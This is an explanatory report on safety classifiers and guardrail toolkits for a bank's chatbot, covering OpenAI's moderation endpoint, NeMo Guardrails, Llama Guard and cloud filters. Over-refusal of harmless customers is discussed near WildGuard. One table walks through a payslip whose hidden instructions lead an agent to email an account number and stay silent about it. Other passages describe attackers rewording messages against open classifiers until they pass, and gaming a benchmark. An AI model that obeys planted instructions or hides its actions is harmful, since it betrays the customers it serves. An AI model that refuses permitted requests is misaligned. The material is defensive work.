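OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the texts that people label next. In its experiment, each round had four steps:

1. The current model scored 500,000 texts from real traffic.
2. OpenAI selected about 2,000 of them, mixing random texts, texts with high scores and texts with scores close to 0.5, about which the model was least certain.
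3. Raters labelled the selected texts.
4. OpenAI added them to the training data and trained a new model.

After three rounds, about 40% of the texts chosen this way violated the policy. Hateful threats were 22 times as common as in a random sample, but still made up only 0.67% of the chosen texts. The method can also miss kinds of abuse that the model confidently classifies as harmless, because raters rarely see them, and only through the random part of the selection.

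OpenAI filled some gaps in its training data with invented examples. An early version of the classifier had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with groups of people as the subject in some and objects such as a black blanket in others. The classifier then had to learn that neither an insult nor a group's name alone makes a sentence hateful.

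These examples helped detect hate, but labelled texts from OpenAI's real traffic helped much more. The figures below are areas under precision-recall curves, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| The same plus 69,000 invented texts | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
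| The same plus 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The invented texts made the classifier worse on graphic violence. The final row gives a large advantage to companies that already run a popular model, because only they have the traffic. It also gives the bank good reason to distrust accuracy figures from public test sets and to try a filter on its own customers' messages.

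Markov and colleagues' comparison with Perspective supports this, as each company's classifier was best at applying that company's definitions. OpenAI's classifier did better in every comparable category on texts labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy, while Perspective did better on Jigsaw's toxic comments, at 0.98 against 0.93. On two outside collections of hate speech, OpenAI's was ahead by a smaller margin, 0.65 to 0.60 and 0.91 to 0.88. OpenAI's classifier also had biases, as the word "gay" could still raise the score for hate and "her" could raise the score for sexual content.

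### The endpoint in 2026

The moderation endpoint is still free. The current model dates from 26 September 2024, and OpenAI built it from GPT-4o, a general model from earlier that year, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The model accepts text and images but not audio. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, lists 13 categories, including one for advice on breaking the law, such as how to shoplift.

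Developers can now request moderation scores together with a model's answer. The model writes its answer as usual, and the developer's software decides what to do with the scores. The scores arrive only after the last word, even when the answer is streamed word by word. A bank must either make customers wait for the whole answer or let them read it before it is checked. It must also decide what to do when the check returns an error. OpenAI warns that a polite refusal can itself be flagged because it mentions the harmful subject.

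The current model's accuracy differs widely between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores of 0.95 for sexual content but 0.64 for threatening harassment, on the measure in the table above. OpenAI ran these tests on public data when it released the model, so they do not measure how well the model handles text generated by 2026 models.

Hartmann and colleagues think that researchers who move from Perspective to this endpoint will repeat their mistake. Like Perspective, the endpoint is free. Its categories are fixed, and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI tells customers that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds, but it also offers the model under a dated name. A bank should use the dated name if it can, and retest before moving to a new version.

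Some software merges OpenAI's separate scores into a single verdict. A toolkit from mozilla.ai, described in *OpenAI moderation*, rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a single threshold. A bank that relied on this verdict alone could not set a strict threshold for threats and a looser one for mentions of violence, which a customer has to make when reporting a mugging. The toolkit also returns the score for each category, so the bank could apply separate thresholds itself.

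None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers mentions of a rival's mortgage, investment advice or promises to waive a fee. None covers swearing either, so the DPD chatbot's poem about its own uselessness would probably have passed. A bank using the endpoint therefore needs other tools to enforce its brand rules. Later open classifiers such as Llama Guard let developers supply their own categories.

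### What "brand-safe" generative AI means

The advertising industry took up the subject in 2023. WFA's *GARM launches Generative AI and Metaverse brand safety playbook* (2023) announced a members' guide on 22 June. GARM wanted brand safety to be part of generative AI and the metaverse before the industry formed habits that would expose advertisers to reputational risk. Three months later, WFA (2023) surveyed 69 senior people at 55 member companies. Legal teams were involved in AI strategy at 71% of the companies and marketing teams at 73%, so the people who had bought brand safety for adverts also had a say in how their firms would use the new models.

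According to MediaPost's *WFA: 80% Of Brands Worry How Agencies Use Generative AI*, 80% of the multinational brands in a later, smaller survey were worried about how their creative and media agencies used generative AI on their behalf. They might worry, for example, that an agency would make a poster from somebody else's artwork or upload a client's unpublished plans to a chatbot. The survey, probably from autumn 2024, drew 54 responses from 48 companies. Only 36% of the companies had contract terms on how their partners could use generative AI. The survey is evidence of demand for better contracts, but it provides little evidence of demand for chatbot filters.

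Sellers meanwhile began to describe generative AI as "brand-safe" or "commercially safe", which could mean either that the developer had the right to use its training data or that the product's output would not offend people or embarrass the firm using it. Adobe used the first meaning when it launched the image generator Firefly in March 2023. It promoted Firefly as safe for commercial use because it had trained the model on licensed stock pictures, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired.

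A product can meet either promise without meeting the other. Suppose the bank's marketing department wants a picture of a family outside their new home. A model trained entirely on licensed photographs could still draw the family in a way that viewers find racist. A model trained on photographs copied without permission could produce an inoffensive picture, but a photographer might then take legal action against the bank.

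The bank would also need different evidence for each. For the training data, it could ask for records of where the pictures came from and a contractual promise to cover legal costs. For the output, it would need recall and false positive rates from a realistic test. The risk framework in the advertisers' primer from WFA (2024), published that February, separates "Information sources" from "Safety of the outputs". Guardrails deal almost entirely with the output. They can catch some legal problems, such as a picture of another company's cartoon character, but they cannot make unlawfully collected training data lawful.

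### NeMo Guardrails and the scripted conversation

A safety classifier enforces the categories it was trained on, which probably don't include the bank's rule about rivals. A toolkit lets the bank write that rule. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, identifies the type of message a customer has sent and follows a script for it. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the original design, in which developers write the scripts in Colang, a language that mixes English with elements of the programming language Python.

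A rule against advice on rival banks' products would have these parts:

| Part | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Message type | Ask about a rival's product |
| Sample messages | "Is Northbank's mortgage cheaper than yours?"; "Which bank has the best credit card?"; "Should I move my savings somewhere else?" |
| Flow | If a customer asks about a rival's product, send the reply about rivals |
| Reply about rivals | "I can only help with our own products. An independent adviser can compare banks for you." |

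Suppose a customer writes, "Would I pay less interest with Northbank?" The software handles this in three steps.

The toolkit first searches the bank's sample messages for those closest in meaning to the customer's message and puts them into a prompt, together with their message types. A language model then uses this prompt to identify the new message's type. The customer's wording need not match any sample. The model should recognise "ask about a rival's product" because similar questions have that label.

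Next, the software looks for a flow that begins with this message type and finds the bank's rule, which is to send the reply about rivals. If the bank had written no flow for such questions, the language model would choose the next step itself, guided by similar flows. This helps with unexpected questions, but the script covers only what the bank thought of in advance.

In the final step, the language model writes a reply that fits the chosen step, or the software sends the bank's fixed text.

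Rebedea and colleagues tested the matching on banking questions, using 231 messages of 77 types. They found that each type needs at least three sample messages for good results, and that even fairly small models could guide a conversation this way. One larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made up new names for the message types. They fixed this by accepting the closest existing name instead of requiring an exact match.

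The toolkit can also use a language model to judge messages and answers. In the original version, the question for judging answers was "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" A recommendation of Northbank's mortgage is legal, ethical and harmless, so this check would not protect the bank's brand. The sample code also blocked any answer whose verdict contained the letters "no", so a verdict of "yes, nothing harmful here" would have caused a block.

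In a test with equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own refused 93% of the harmful ones. With checks on both input and output, the system blocked nearly 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. At the same rates, the bank would block 990 of its 1,000 violating exchanges and about 20,000 acceptable ones, which gives a precision of less than 5%. The bank's results might be worse, because Rebedea and colleagues chose the requests with the highest harm ratings, which are presumably among the easiest to recognise.

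Another check addresses the Air Canada problem by using a language model to judge whether the source document supports the drafted answer. In a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, it was right 80% of the time. If its error rate were the same for both kinds, and nearly all of the bank's answers were correct, it would reject about 200,000 good answers a month. The bank could reasonably use it for questions about mortgages and fees, where mistakes are expensive, and leave it off for questions about opening hours.

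For questions without a source document, the toolkit can have the model answer several times and check whether the answers agree, since a model that invents facts often invents different ones each time. Rebedea and colleagues tested this on only 20 questions, all based on false premises. GPT-3.5 Turbo handled 65% of them acceptably without the check and 95% with it, a difference of six questions.

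NVIDIA's team advised developers to combine the toolkit with a model's own refusal training rather than rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

### Guardrails AI and the second attempt

Guardrails AI, another open-source toolkit from 2023, mainly checks the model's output. The developer attaches validators, which are small programs that pass or fail a text, and chooses what happens when the text fails. A validator may look for certain words, check that a date is in the right format or, according to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), use a separate classifier for something like toxicity.

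In this style, the bank's rule would be: "The answer must not recommend a rival bank's product. If it does, ask the model to rewrite it. If the second answer also fails, send the reply about rivals." It would work as follows:

1. A customer asks about mortgage rates, and the model drafts "Our rate is 4.9%. Northbank charges 4.6%, so you should apply there."
2. The validator finds the recommendation of Northbank and fails the draft.
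3. The toolkit sends the draft back to the model, explains which rule it broke and asks for a new version.
4. The model writes "Our rate is 4.9%, and you can apply online", which passes.

The bank could instead choose a repair, in which the software deletes the offending sentence without calling the model again. This is cheaper but riskier, because the remaining sentences may not make sense together or may leave out a condition the customer needed to know.

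How well the rule works depends on the validator. The simplest validator searches for rivals' names. It would reject a helpful answer about transferring money to an account at Northbank, a rival, but allow "the bank across the road is cheaper". A language model could distinguish these cases better, but using one as the validator adds a model call to every answer.

The bank's NeMo script and its Guardrails AI rule would miss different things. The script acts on the customer's question. If someone asks for the cheapest way to borrow £5,000 and the model suggests Northbank's loan, the question may not match any sample message, so the flow never starts. The Guardrails AI rule would catch that answer. But the script can stop a question about rivals before the model writes anything. A careful bank might use both, since NeMo Guardrails can also check output.

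### The price of each check

Every call to a language model costs money and usually keeps the customer waiting. Rebedea and colleagues reported that NeMo's three-step method took about three times as long as an ordinary answer and cost about three times as much. The steps have to run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. At the time, NVIDIA was looking into combining them in a single call.

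The table applies the original designs to the bank's million exchanges. It assumes that the bank runs each check on every exchange, that the comparison of answers uses three drafts, and that 1% of answers fail the Guardrails AI rule once.

| Check | Extra model calls per exchange | Extra calls a month |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo's scripted flow | 2 | 2 million |
| Language model judges the customer's message | 1 | 1 million |
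| Language model judges the answer | 1 | 1 million |
| Comparison with a source document | 1 | 1 million |
| Comparison of three drafts | 3 | 3 million |
| Search for rivals' names | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite after a failed answer | 1, for failed answers only | 10,000 |

Calls differ in cost, since a judge that answers only yes or no finishes much sooner than a model that writes three paragraphs, and a small model can often do the judging. Still, a bank that ran the scripted flow, both judges and the comparison with a source document would make six calls instead of one. Rewrites are rare enough to add little to the bill, but a customer whose answer is rewritten waits about twice as long.

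These costs favour running cheap checks on every answer and expensive ones only where needed. The bank could search every answer for rivals' names and, only when one appears, call a language model to decide whether the answer gives advice or merely explains a transfer. If 2% of answers named a rival, this would add 20,000 calls a month instead of a million, though the search would still miss answers that refer to a rival without naming it, such as "the bank across the road".

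NVIDIA still offers NeMo Guardrails. The validator's pass-or-fail design has spread beyond Guardrails AI. For example, the mozilla.ai toolkit converts OpenAI's moderation scores into a pass or a fail.

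## Open safety classifiers, 2023 to 2026

A bank that uses OpenAI's moderation endpoint has to accept OpenAI's categories and send its customers' messages to OpenAI. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a safety classifier that a firm can download, run on its own machines and give a different list of categories. Most of the open classifiers released since then use the same basic design.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

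Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further for a single job. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each check, software gives the model one long text with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids
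- the conversation
- the format in which to answer

The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the categories that the text breaks.

In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant says to steal one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe under the category for criminal planning. Earlier tools such as Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint scored text the same way regardless of who wrote it. Distinguishing the user from the assistant matters to a bank, because customers may reasonably ask how card fraud works, but the bank's assistant should not give them instructions for committing it.

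Llama Guard came with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues presented them as a sample that developers could replace. To make the model apply whatever list it receives, they removed categories that the text did not violate from some training examples. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". Advice to steal something, for example, is safe under a list that contains only sexual content. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

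### Setting a threshold

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the verdict is already settled by the first one, and Inan and colleagues took the classifier's score from that token's probability. A developer can turn the two probabilities into a score between 0 and 1:

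score = P("unsafe") ÷ (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))

Suppose Llama Guard checks one of the bank's answers and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant tokens. The score is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. The answer would pass if the bank went by the more probable word, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.25 would block it.

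The bank needs labelled examples from its own traffic to choose a sensible threshold. Suppose its employees collect 200 exchanges that break the policy and 10,000 that don't, and run Llama Guard on all of them. The results below are invented, and the last three columns apply them to the bank's usual monthly traffic.

| Threshold | Violations caught, of 200 | Ordinary exchanges flagged, of 10,000 | Violations caught a month | False alarms a month | Precision |
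|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 300 | 950 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 176 | 100 | 880 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 140 | 10 | 700 | 999 | 41% |

A threshold of 0.5 is a bad choice for this bank if a flag blocks the answer automatically, because more than nine in ten of the blocked exchanges would be acceptable. It might be fine if a flag only sends the exchange to a reviewer and the bank has enough staff to read nearly 11,000 exchanges a month.

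The model gives one score for the whole list of categories. To set a stricter threshold for threats than for drugs, the bank would have to run the model once per category, with only that category on the list. With six categories, that would be six million calls a month instead of one million.

### Training data and original results

Meta's dataset was small, with 13,997 prompts and as many responses. The prompts came from data on harmlessness collected by the AI company Anthropic, and an internal version of Llama generated the responses. Meta's red team, which usually attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, labelled both. Meta used three quarters of the examples for training and the rest for testing. Some categories were tiny, such as suicide and self-harm, which had only 89 prompts compared with 3,915 for criminal planning. The test result for self-harm therefore rests on about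 two dozen prompts.

The scores below are areas under precision-recall curves, the measure OpenAI had used for its own classifier.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's endpoint | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, messages from real users of a chatbot | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

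Meta's and OpenAI's classifiers each did best on their own company's test, as OpenAI's and Jigsaw's had in OpenAI's earlier comparison. ToxicChat is the fairest of the four tests because nobody had trained any of the classifiers on it, and all three did much worse there. The figures are nearly three years old and are little help in choosing a classifier now.

A good test result can mislead a buyer. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86% of the harmful prompts in Meta's test, with a precision of 88%. But nearly half of Meta's prompts were harmful, and harmful prompts are much rarer in the bank's traffic. With the same error rates there, precision would fall below 1%. The bank would probably do much better in practice, because questions about mortgage fees are easier to recognise as harmless than the harmless prompts in a collection about harm.

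### The MLCommons hazard list

Inan and colleagues complained that they could not compare classifiers properly because every developer used different categories. In April 2024, MLCommons, a non-profit industry association known for its tests of computing speed, published a shared list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a small group wrote it over ten weeks, interviewing 12 experts from civil society and reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than ten sets of community guidelines from the industry. The list first had 13 categories and now has 12, because elections became part of "specialized advice". Meta adopted the shared taxonomy for Llama Guard 2 and 3, according to *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026).

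*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazard categories in three groups. Physical hazards, such as violent crime, can injure somebody. Nonphysical hazards, such as defamation, do other kinds of harm. Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which a firm may leave out if they are harmless in its product. For most crimes, an answer may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it.

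The rule on specialised advice matters most for the bank. An answer may contain financial advice if it also contains a disclaimer, and raters must not consider whether the advice is any good. "Put all your savings into gold, but consult a qualified adviser" is therefore acceptable, while "Keep some savings for emergencies" is not, because it has no disclaimer. Raters can apply this rule consistently without knowing any finance, but it gives little protection to a bank that wants its assistant to give no investment advice.

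MLCommons did not intend the list to cover misalignment. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons said the benchmark built on it was aimed at "AI product safety", which he described as "near-term, practical, business value oriented."

The list has a good deal in common with the one GARM wrote for advertisers.

| MLCommons | Nearest GARM category | Main difference |
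|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate speech | Similar subject |
| Violent crimes | Terrorism | MLCommons treats terrorism as one violent crime among several |
| Indiscriminate weapons; nonviolent crimes (illegal firearms) | Arms and ammunition | GARM also grades news and films about guns |
| Intellectual property | Online piracy | MLCommons covers any infringement |
| Sexual content | Adult content | MLCommons allows a firm to switch this category off |
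| Specialised advice | None | An advert beside bad advice was not among GARM's concerns |
| None | Debated social issues, spam, misinformation | MLCommons lists only false statements that damage a living person (defamation) |

Both lists also separate describing a subject from promoting it. These similarities don't show that MLCommons borrowed from GARM, since anyone listing content that companies dislike would probably include hate, weapons and sex. GARM may have influenced MLCommons indirectly through the community guidelines that MLCommons reviewed, because Meta told advertisers that Facebook's rules matched GARM's floor, but no link is documented. GARM sorted content into levels of risk and let advertisers choose among them, whereas MLCommons only judges whether an answer is acceptable.

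### What later classifiers changed

Llama Guard will normally label a refusal "safe", because a refusal contains nothing harmful, so a firm that looks only at these labels could miss that its assistant refuses half its customers. WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, classifies whether the message is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The bank could use these labels to search for refusals of harmless messages, such as the one from the customer who writes that she is on the phone with a fraudster. Without a refusal label, it would find these cases only by reading random exchanges or waiting for complaints.

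Examples were also scarce, as Meta's 89 prompts about self-harm suggest. Google's ShieldGemma relied on synthetic training data written by a language model. According to Kim, ShieldGemma improved on Llama Guard by 10.8% on precision and recall combined.

To create training data for a safety classifier, Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, drew up a taxonomy of 996 labels and had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each. They then altered prompts repeatedly until existing safety models failed to catch them, and had three other language models judge whether the results were still unsafe. They also generated harmless texts on the same subjects so that the classifier would not flag every mention of a weapon or a drug. Synthetic data is cheap, but it can also make a classifier worse, as OpenAI's synthetic data did for graphic violence.

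General classifiers can also lack the vocabulary to recognise a harmful request. Choi, Kim and colleagues, some of whom work at the South Korean bank KakaoBank, give an example in *ExpGuard* (2026): "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help making assets look safer than they are. The team collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, then had GPT-4o write harmful prompts that used them. Three other language models sorted the results into categories, and the team kept a text only if at least two chose the same category.

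The classifier's training data is stricter than many banks would want. It labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, although the note beside the example says that this practice, betting on every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit, isn't always illegal. A bank that adopted the classifier would also adopt this judgement, perhaps without noticing.

IBM's Granite Guardian covers the usual categories, such as crime and hate, but also checks whether an answer agrees with the documents the model retrieved, as NeMo Guardrails can.

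Some classifiers have a third label for content that is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard uses "Needs Caution", and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, uses "controversial". The firm using the classifier decides how to treat this content. A bank might treat "controversial" as unsafe in an app for teenagers and as safe in a tool for its fraud investigators, who have to discuss crime.

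One version of Qwen3Guard also checks an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete. This lets the bank show each word immediately and stop the answer if a problem appears. But the bank can't take back what the customer has already read, and a sentence can look bad before it is finished. For example, "Transfer all your money to this account" might continue with "is what a fraudster will tell you".

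### Policies in the customer's own words

Llama Guard accepts a new list of categories, but there is limited evidence that it applies an unfamiliar one well. On OpenAI's test set, it scored 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding a few examples for each of OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.872. Switching lists made little difference, presumably because both companies forbid much the same things. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would enforce a different kind of rule, such as a bank's rule against recommending a competitor's mortgage.

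Several later models are meant to apply policies that their developers never saw. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes two others: DynaGuard, for user-defined policies, and PolicyGuard-4B, which detects policy violations.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, explains how to train a model to do this. The team started with ordinary texts and their usual labels, then had a larger model write new rules for each text, for example by adding a category or widening an existing one, so that the right answer depended on the rules as well as the text. Meta had done something similar by removing categories and changing "unsafe" to "safe", but its method could only take rules away.

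Alibaba's training set was also far larger, with 2.8 million examples before the team added those with changing rules. Language models labelled the initial examples, with a second model checking the first one's labels.

The bank could write this policy:

1. Flag any answer that advises for or against a particular investment.
2. Allow facts about our own accounts and explanations of how investments work.
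3. Flag any answer that recommends another bank's product.

Suppose a customer asks whether to keep £5,000 in savings or buy gold, and the assistant drafts: "Gold can fall in value, while our savings account pays 4%. Most people with £5,000 keep it in savings."

| Part of the draft | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Gold can fall in value, while our savings account pays 4%." | Line 2 | Allow, because it only states facts |
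| "Most people with £5,000 keep it in savings." | Line 1 | Flag, because it steers the customer away from gold |
| Whole answer | Line 1 | Flag |

The bank would want this verdict, but a real classifier might return a different one. The second sentence doesn't literally advise anything, so a model or an employee could reasonably allow it. The bank can resolve the ambiguity by adding "including by saying what most people do" to line 1. This change needs no new training data and takes effect with the next message.

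This draft would also fail the MLCommons rule, but only because it lacks a disclaimer. If the assistant added "please consult a qualified adviser", the answer would meet that rule and still break the bank's policy. Line 2 is an exception, and AWS tells its customers not to write exceptions into a denied topic. The bank should test that line with particular care, by collecting harmless answers about its own accounts and checking that they pass.

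### What a verdict costs

Opir is a family of encoders, which process the whole text at once and output scores, whereas decoders such as Llama Guard generate their answer token by token. A developer supplies the text and a list of labels, such as "toxicity" and "jailbreak", and the model gives each label a score between 0 and 1. Every label whose score reaches the threshold applies. Because the labels are supplied with the text, the developer can change them without retraining the model.

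Stepanov and Smechov timed several classifiers on texts of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The last column shows how long each classifier would take to check each of the bank's million exchanges once, based on the throughput they measured.

| Classifier | Type | Typical delay | Time for a million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge | Small encoder | 9 milliseconds | 33 minutes |
| Opir-multitask-large | Larger encoder | 26 milliseconds | 5.5 hours |
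| Qwen3Guard 8B | Decoder | 91 milliseconds | 4.2 hours |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Decoder | 98 milliseconds | 4.5 hours |
| WildGuard | Decoder | 243 milliseconds | 9.6 hours |

They claim that every version of Opir is at least ten times as fast as Nemotron, but their own figures support this only for Opir-edge, which was also the least accurate of the 11 classifiers they compared. The larger encoder was about as accurate as Nemotron on average and answered nearly four times as quickly, but it took longer to process a million texts. Neither measure of speed matters very much for the bank, because even WildGuard would need its machine for less than ten hours a month, and few customers would notice a quarter-second delay.

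Stepanov and Smechov did not time any classifier that reasons before giving its verdict, but the added delay is easy to estimate roughly. If a model generates 50 tokens a second and writes 150 tokens of reasoning, the customer waits three more seconds. A million exchanges handled one at a time would take more than 800 extra hours.

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard avoids most of this delay by giving its verdict in the first token and writing an explanation only on request. The explanation is useful to a reviewer, but it comes too late to improve the verdict and may not describe what led the model to it. NVIDIA offers a reasoning classifier with a fast mode and a slow one, so a firm using it can choose which messages to check more slowly.

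The bank could also use the reasoning model only for exchanges that an encoder classified with low confidence. But the reasoning model would then never receive violations that the encoder had passed with high confidence, so the bank would also have to send it a random sample of passed exchanges to estimate how many violations the encoder had missed.

Long conversations also require more processing. If the bank checks the whole conversation after every exchange, the classifier processes the earlier exchanges again each time. For ten exchanges of 200 tokens each, it processes 11,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Kim tried to reduce the number of tokens by training classifiers on a list of the user's messages without the assistant's answers, which cut a typical conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173. With this method, one version of Qwen3Guard caught 94% of attacks, up from 55%, while Llama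 Guard's detection rate fell from 75% to about 24%. The method doesn't help with brand safety, because it discards everything the assistant said.

### Classifiers for an agent's actions

An assistant that can open files and send emails can do harm without writing anything offensive. For example, a payslip that a customer uploads for a mortgage application might contain hidden instructions telling the assistant to email her account number to a stranger.

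| Step | Taken alone | As part of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the payslip | It contains salary figures and a note about where to send "confirmation" | The note gives the assistant an order that did not come from the customer |
| It looks up her account number | This is normal for a mortgage application | The payslip, not the customer, asked for it |
| It emails the number to an outside address | The email is short and polite | The address came from the payslip |
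| It tells her that her payslip has been received | The message is true and harmless | It does not mention the email |

A text filter that checks only messages and answers would let the whole conversation through. A filter for personal data might catch the email if the bank also checked calls to other software, but the bank can't block every email that contains an account number. The email is harmful because of where the order and the address came from, and a classifier can detect this only from the record of all the steps.

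AgentDoG's developers designed it to classify records of agents' actions and diagnose risks from tool use, tool outputs and multi-step tasks. Pham and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind do not transfer well. AgentDoG did best on records of agents' actions and worse on custom policies, while PolicyGuard-4B did well on a test of policies and failed on agents' records. A firm could buy several classifiers to cover every format, but each would need its own thresholds and tests.

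Pham and colleagues tried to train one small model, UniGuard, for all of these formats. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in other forms. A request to leak data, for example, could become a long conversation, or a record of one agent or of several working together. They then trained UniGuard to label each version correctly, to represent versions of the same case in similar ways internally, and to be no more confident than its results justified.

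The last aim compares the model's confidence across versions of the same leak. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 when the leak appears as a simple request, but only 0.40 and 0.60 when it appears in two agents' records. The other two versions average 0.50, so training lowers the model's confidence in the simple request. Training penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, on the theory that a person can review a doubtful case but nobody will review one that the model confidently passed.

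Every public classifier that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy in at least one unfamiliar format. In such a format, a score of 0.9 might be right only 60% of the time, so a bank can't rely on a threshold chosen on ordinary chats for an agent that moves money. UniGuard's gap was much smaller than that of the model it started from, but language models wrote most of its training data, and real agents' records may be messier.

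The bank also has to decide when to run the check. A classifier that runs after the task is complete can report that the email went out but cannot stop it. One that runs before every step processes a growing record each time, so the cost rises as it does with long conversations. A reasonable compromise is to run it only before actions that are hard to undo, such as transfers and outside emails.

### Why developers give these models away

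Inan and colleagues wanted people to use Llama Guard without depending on paid services with limited bandwidth, and to adapt it to their own needs. Alibaba's team hoped to support research on classifiers that reason and their use in real products. Choi and colleagues invited others to extend their method to other professions.

These reasons are believable. Researchers did build on Llama Guard, and, unlike with Perspective, nobody can change or withdraw a classifier that runs on the bank's own machines. The bank can repeat a measurement years later and know that any difference comes from its customers' messages.

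The companies have commercial reasons too, although these are inferred from their interests rather than stated. Meta's guide for developers who use Llama 2 recommends guardrails on all inputs and outputs, so a free classifier makes Meta's main model easier to adopt. Google, IBM and Alibaba also built their classifiers on their own model families, and a developer who learns to run one may well choose another model from the same family. A free filter also helps make safety the job of whoever deploys the model. If developers favour narrow fixes, a habit *A Different Approach to AI Safety* criticises, free classifiers probably strengthen it by making one such fix cheaper.

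Open release also helps attackers. An attacker with a copy of the bank's classifier can privately reword a message thousands of times until it passes, then send only that version to the bank. Stepanov and Smechov used much the same method to produce difficult training examples, so the method is practical. Inan and colleagues also warned that text in a conversation might manipulate Llama Guard itself, because it is a language model and can follow instructions it was meant only to classify.

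For a related reason, MLCommons keeps secret which classifiers judge its current benchmark and what data they were trained on. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that its first benchmark used Llama Guard to judge models' answers to more than 43,000 prompts. Because anyone could download Llama Guard, a developer could have used it to block every answer it flagged and received an excellent grade, even if the product still gave harmful answers that Llama Guard misses. The problem did not arise because MLCommons tested models without guardrails that time. The current version uses several classifiers together, and MLCommons keeps them confidential so that nobody can use them as a filter to obtain a perfect score.

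Even if the classifier is free, the bank has to pay for machines to run it and for people to write the policy, label a few thousand exchanges and choose the thresholds. It has to repeat much of this work whenever it changes the model behind the assistant.

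## Content filters sold by the cloud providers, 2023 to 2026

If the bank doesn't want to run a classifier itself, it can use a filter from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Microsoft has offered Azure AI Content Safety since 2023. Amazon made Bedrock Guardrails generally available on 23 April 2024, according to AWS News Feed (2024). Google's filter is Model Armor.

### Severity and confidence

The three services look for similar kinds of harm.

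| | Azure AI Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| What the customer sets | How severe content must be before the filter acts | How confident the classifier must be | How confident the classifier must be |
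| On from the start | All four categories, plus checks for jailbreaks and copied material | Nothing | The filter for child sexual abuse material |
| What a customer may switch off | The harm filters only with Microsoft's approval, most other checks freely | Everything | Everything except the filter for child sexual abuse material |

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. Suppose one bank customer writes "your branch manager is an idiot", and another writes "I know what time your branch manager walks home". The first is a mild insult, which a classifier can label with near certainty. The second may be a serious threat or may come from a neighbour. A filter that acts only on high confidence would catch the insult and could easily miss the threat. A filter that acts only on high severity would ignore the insult, but it would catch the threat only if the classifier labelled it as one. The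 bank cares far more about the threat, so it should test remarks like this one before relying on either setting.

Google's "high" setting flags the least content, like Microsoft's and unlike Amazon's. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises customers to start with "high" for hate speech and harassment. For general harm categories, it advises against the most sensitive setting, which is likely to block harmless text. Google describes the risk of false positives as very low at "high", moderate at the middle setting and high at the most sensitive, but gives no rates.

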